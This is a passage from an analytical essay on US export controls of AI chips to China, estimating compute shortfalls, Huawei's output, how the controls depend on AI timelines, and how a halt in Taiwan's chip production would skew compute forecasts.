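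Actual growth in 2025 was a little faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old in December. OpenAI's stock grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so it added 78% of its year-end compute within the year.

The formula also gives the shortfall after a complete cut-off. A country that has bought nothing for two years lacks the part of its stock that would have been less than two years old. The table compares AI chips with machine tools, assuming for illustration that machine tools last 20 years and that their stock grows 3% a year.

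| Time since cut-off | Shortfall in AI compute | Shortfall in machine tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 7% |
| 2 years | 85% | 13% |
| 3 years | 95% | 19% |

These are shortfalls against what the country would otherwise have had. Its existing chips keep working, so it can still do everything it did before the cut-off, but it can't train the larger models or serve the additional users that countries still buying chips can. Weapons are more like machine tools in this respect, since an army without new tanks still has most of its old ones.

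Stockpiles also run out faster when purchases are growing. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile equal to one year of purchases at today's rate lasts about eight and a half months.

Domestic production reduces the shortfall. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the 660,000 that smugglers brought in were a third of the total. To grow 2.5-fold in a year, it would need 5 million. With no new supply it would be 60% short of that, but Huawei's expected output of 880,000 in 2026 would cut the shortfall to about 42%. This estimate leaves out other Chinese designers, smuggling, legal imports and rented chips, so the true shortfall is smaller.

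A cut-off loses force only if domestic output grows faster than demand. If Huawei's production grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as demand, it would cover the same fraction of China's needs every year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, hardly more than in 2026. Reaching the optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million in 2030 would then require growth of 3.5-fold to 4.2-fold a year, fast enough to weaken the controls considerably. But that calculation combines a mid-range estimate for 2028 with an optimistic one for 2030, so it probably overstates the growth rate.

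A country whose AI chips are mostly recent can also recover quickly once sales resume. McGuire considered a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 does as many operations a second as an H100, so those chips alone would supply all 3 million H100 equivalents that China needed to stay on the 2.5-fold trend. One year of generous licences could undo most of the effect of a long cut-off, at least in quantity.

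### Does the value of controls depend on when transformative AI arrives?

Many supporters of strict export controls expect transformative AI, meaning AI capable of reshaping economies and military power, within a few years. If it arrives that soon, delaying China by two or three years could cover the whole period that matters. If it takes 15 years, China has time to build its own chip supply, and American companies will have given up sales for little.

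The argument holds only if transformative AI comes soon, compute is decisive in building or using it, China cannot replace the missing chips in time, and the country that gets there first keeps its advantage long enough to matter.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that extremely powerful AI could emerge by 2026 or 2027 and give its owner a military advantage. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser under Biden, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that if superintelligence is coming, the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain, because it would be hard to imitate quickly. By superintelligence they meant AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat Amodei's dates with some caution. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told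 an interviewer that he adds a few years to the dates AI executives give because of their incentives, which took him to about 2030 or a little later.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, accepts the second premise but emphasizes running models. He argues that a trained model changes little by itself, and that the economic and military gains come from using it at scale, which takes a lot of compute. He also thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long term unless AI has large effects in the short term.

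Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, fears that controls on chips will create Chinese competitors in an industry that America dominates. He would sell China finished chips but tighten controls on the machines that make them. Controls on chips can affect AI within a year or two, the time a developer needs to install the chips and train a model. Controls on machines take several years to reduce chip output, so they matter more if transformative AI comes in the 2030s.

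Brookings rejected the first premise in February 2026, writing that AI progress seemed to have plateaued. That claim has not held up well, because models kept improving through the year. But a weaker version of its policy point still holds, since faster progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close or that its first owner would gain a permanent lead.

The hardest objection concerns algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations, and a shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to look for them. If two countries' effective compute grows at the same rate, a country with R times less compute reaches the other's current level after

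delay = ln R ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so R, the ratio of the two shares, is about 7. If effective compute grew only through hardware, at 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 2.2 years. If better algorithms also made each operation three times as productive every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year and the delay would be about one year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the delay that a given shortage of chips can cause.

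The objection is weaker for running models than for training them. Better algorithms let both countries serve more users per chip, but the country with seven times as many chips can still run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem, and that money never was.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such policy comes too late if AI timelines are short, and that if they are long, the winner will be the country that makes better use of AI. After discussion, its author conceded that export controls on chips probably matter. The original argument did not address medium-length timelines. If the decisive period is roughly 2028 to 2035, existing controls will have had time to work, and China probably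 won't have had time to replace what it lost.

History helps most with the third premise, since no earlier challenger mastered a machine as complex as a scanner within a few years. It can't show when transformative AI will arrive.

Success would also bring the danger of an attack on TSMC. Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that if AI gave only the United States an overwhelming military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion.

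### What a halt in Taiwan would do to a forecast

Most compute forecasts multiply growth rates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, combined 1.35-fold yearly growth in chip efficiency with 1.65-fold yearly growth in production, and projected that the world's stock of AI compute would rise from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Neither rate allows for a long halt at TSMC, because no such halt occurred in the years used to estimate them.

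Export controls mainly change which countries get the chips. While AI chips are scarce, other buyers take most of those that China can't buy, so a change in American policy can make a forecast for China badly wrong but hardly affect one for the world. A halt in Taiwan's chip production, by contrast, would reduce the world total.

Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). China's output would fall by 11% and America's by 6.6%. Those figures include lost trade and shipping as well as lost chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies that use chips found that there were generally no good short-term responses to such a disruption.

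For AI compute, the length of the halt matters most. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far gloomier prediction that the world's processor output would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI compute should grow 4.6-fold in 20 months. A forecast based on that trend would be 4.6 times too high if no new chips were made in that time. It would be 2.7 times too high if a fifth of production survived in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere, though that fraction is a guess.

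Whether the normal growth rate was 2.5-fold or 3.3-fold a year would matter much less, changing the forecast by a factor of about 1.6 over 20 months.

The halt would not affect data centres at once. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, so several months' worth of chips would still be waiting for installation. Even if growth later resumed at its old rate, the stock of chips would stay smaller than it would have been without the halt, unless manufacturers built extra capacity to catch up.

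The United States might keep its lead, since most of the existing chips are there. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 20 months, around a tenth of what the United States had at the end of 2025. The forum post also predicts that the United States would stay ahead, but describes this as uncertain because much depends on how fast each country could expand its own production.

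ICLE warns that effective export controls could make war more likely, because China would have less to lose if it were already cut off from Taiwan's best chips. But China still imports many chips that are less advanced. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, which suggests that the risk of losing those imports still does much to deter it from war.

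A forecaster can handle this risk by estimating the chance of a halt separately, then combining the forecasts with and without one. A wider band around the trend line would not represent the risk well, because the result is likely to be either near the trend or far below it. The forum post quotes a prediction market that gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though it describes the first figure as a bit high. Even much lower odds would matter, because a 90% range leaves only a 5% chance of a result below its lower end. Anyone who puts the chance of a long halt above 5% should therefore give a range that includes outcomes where Taiwan has stopped producing.
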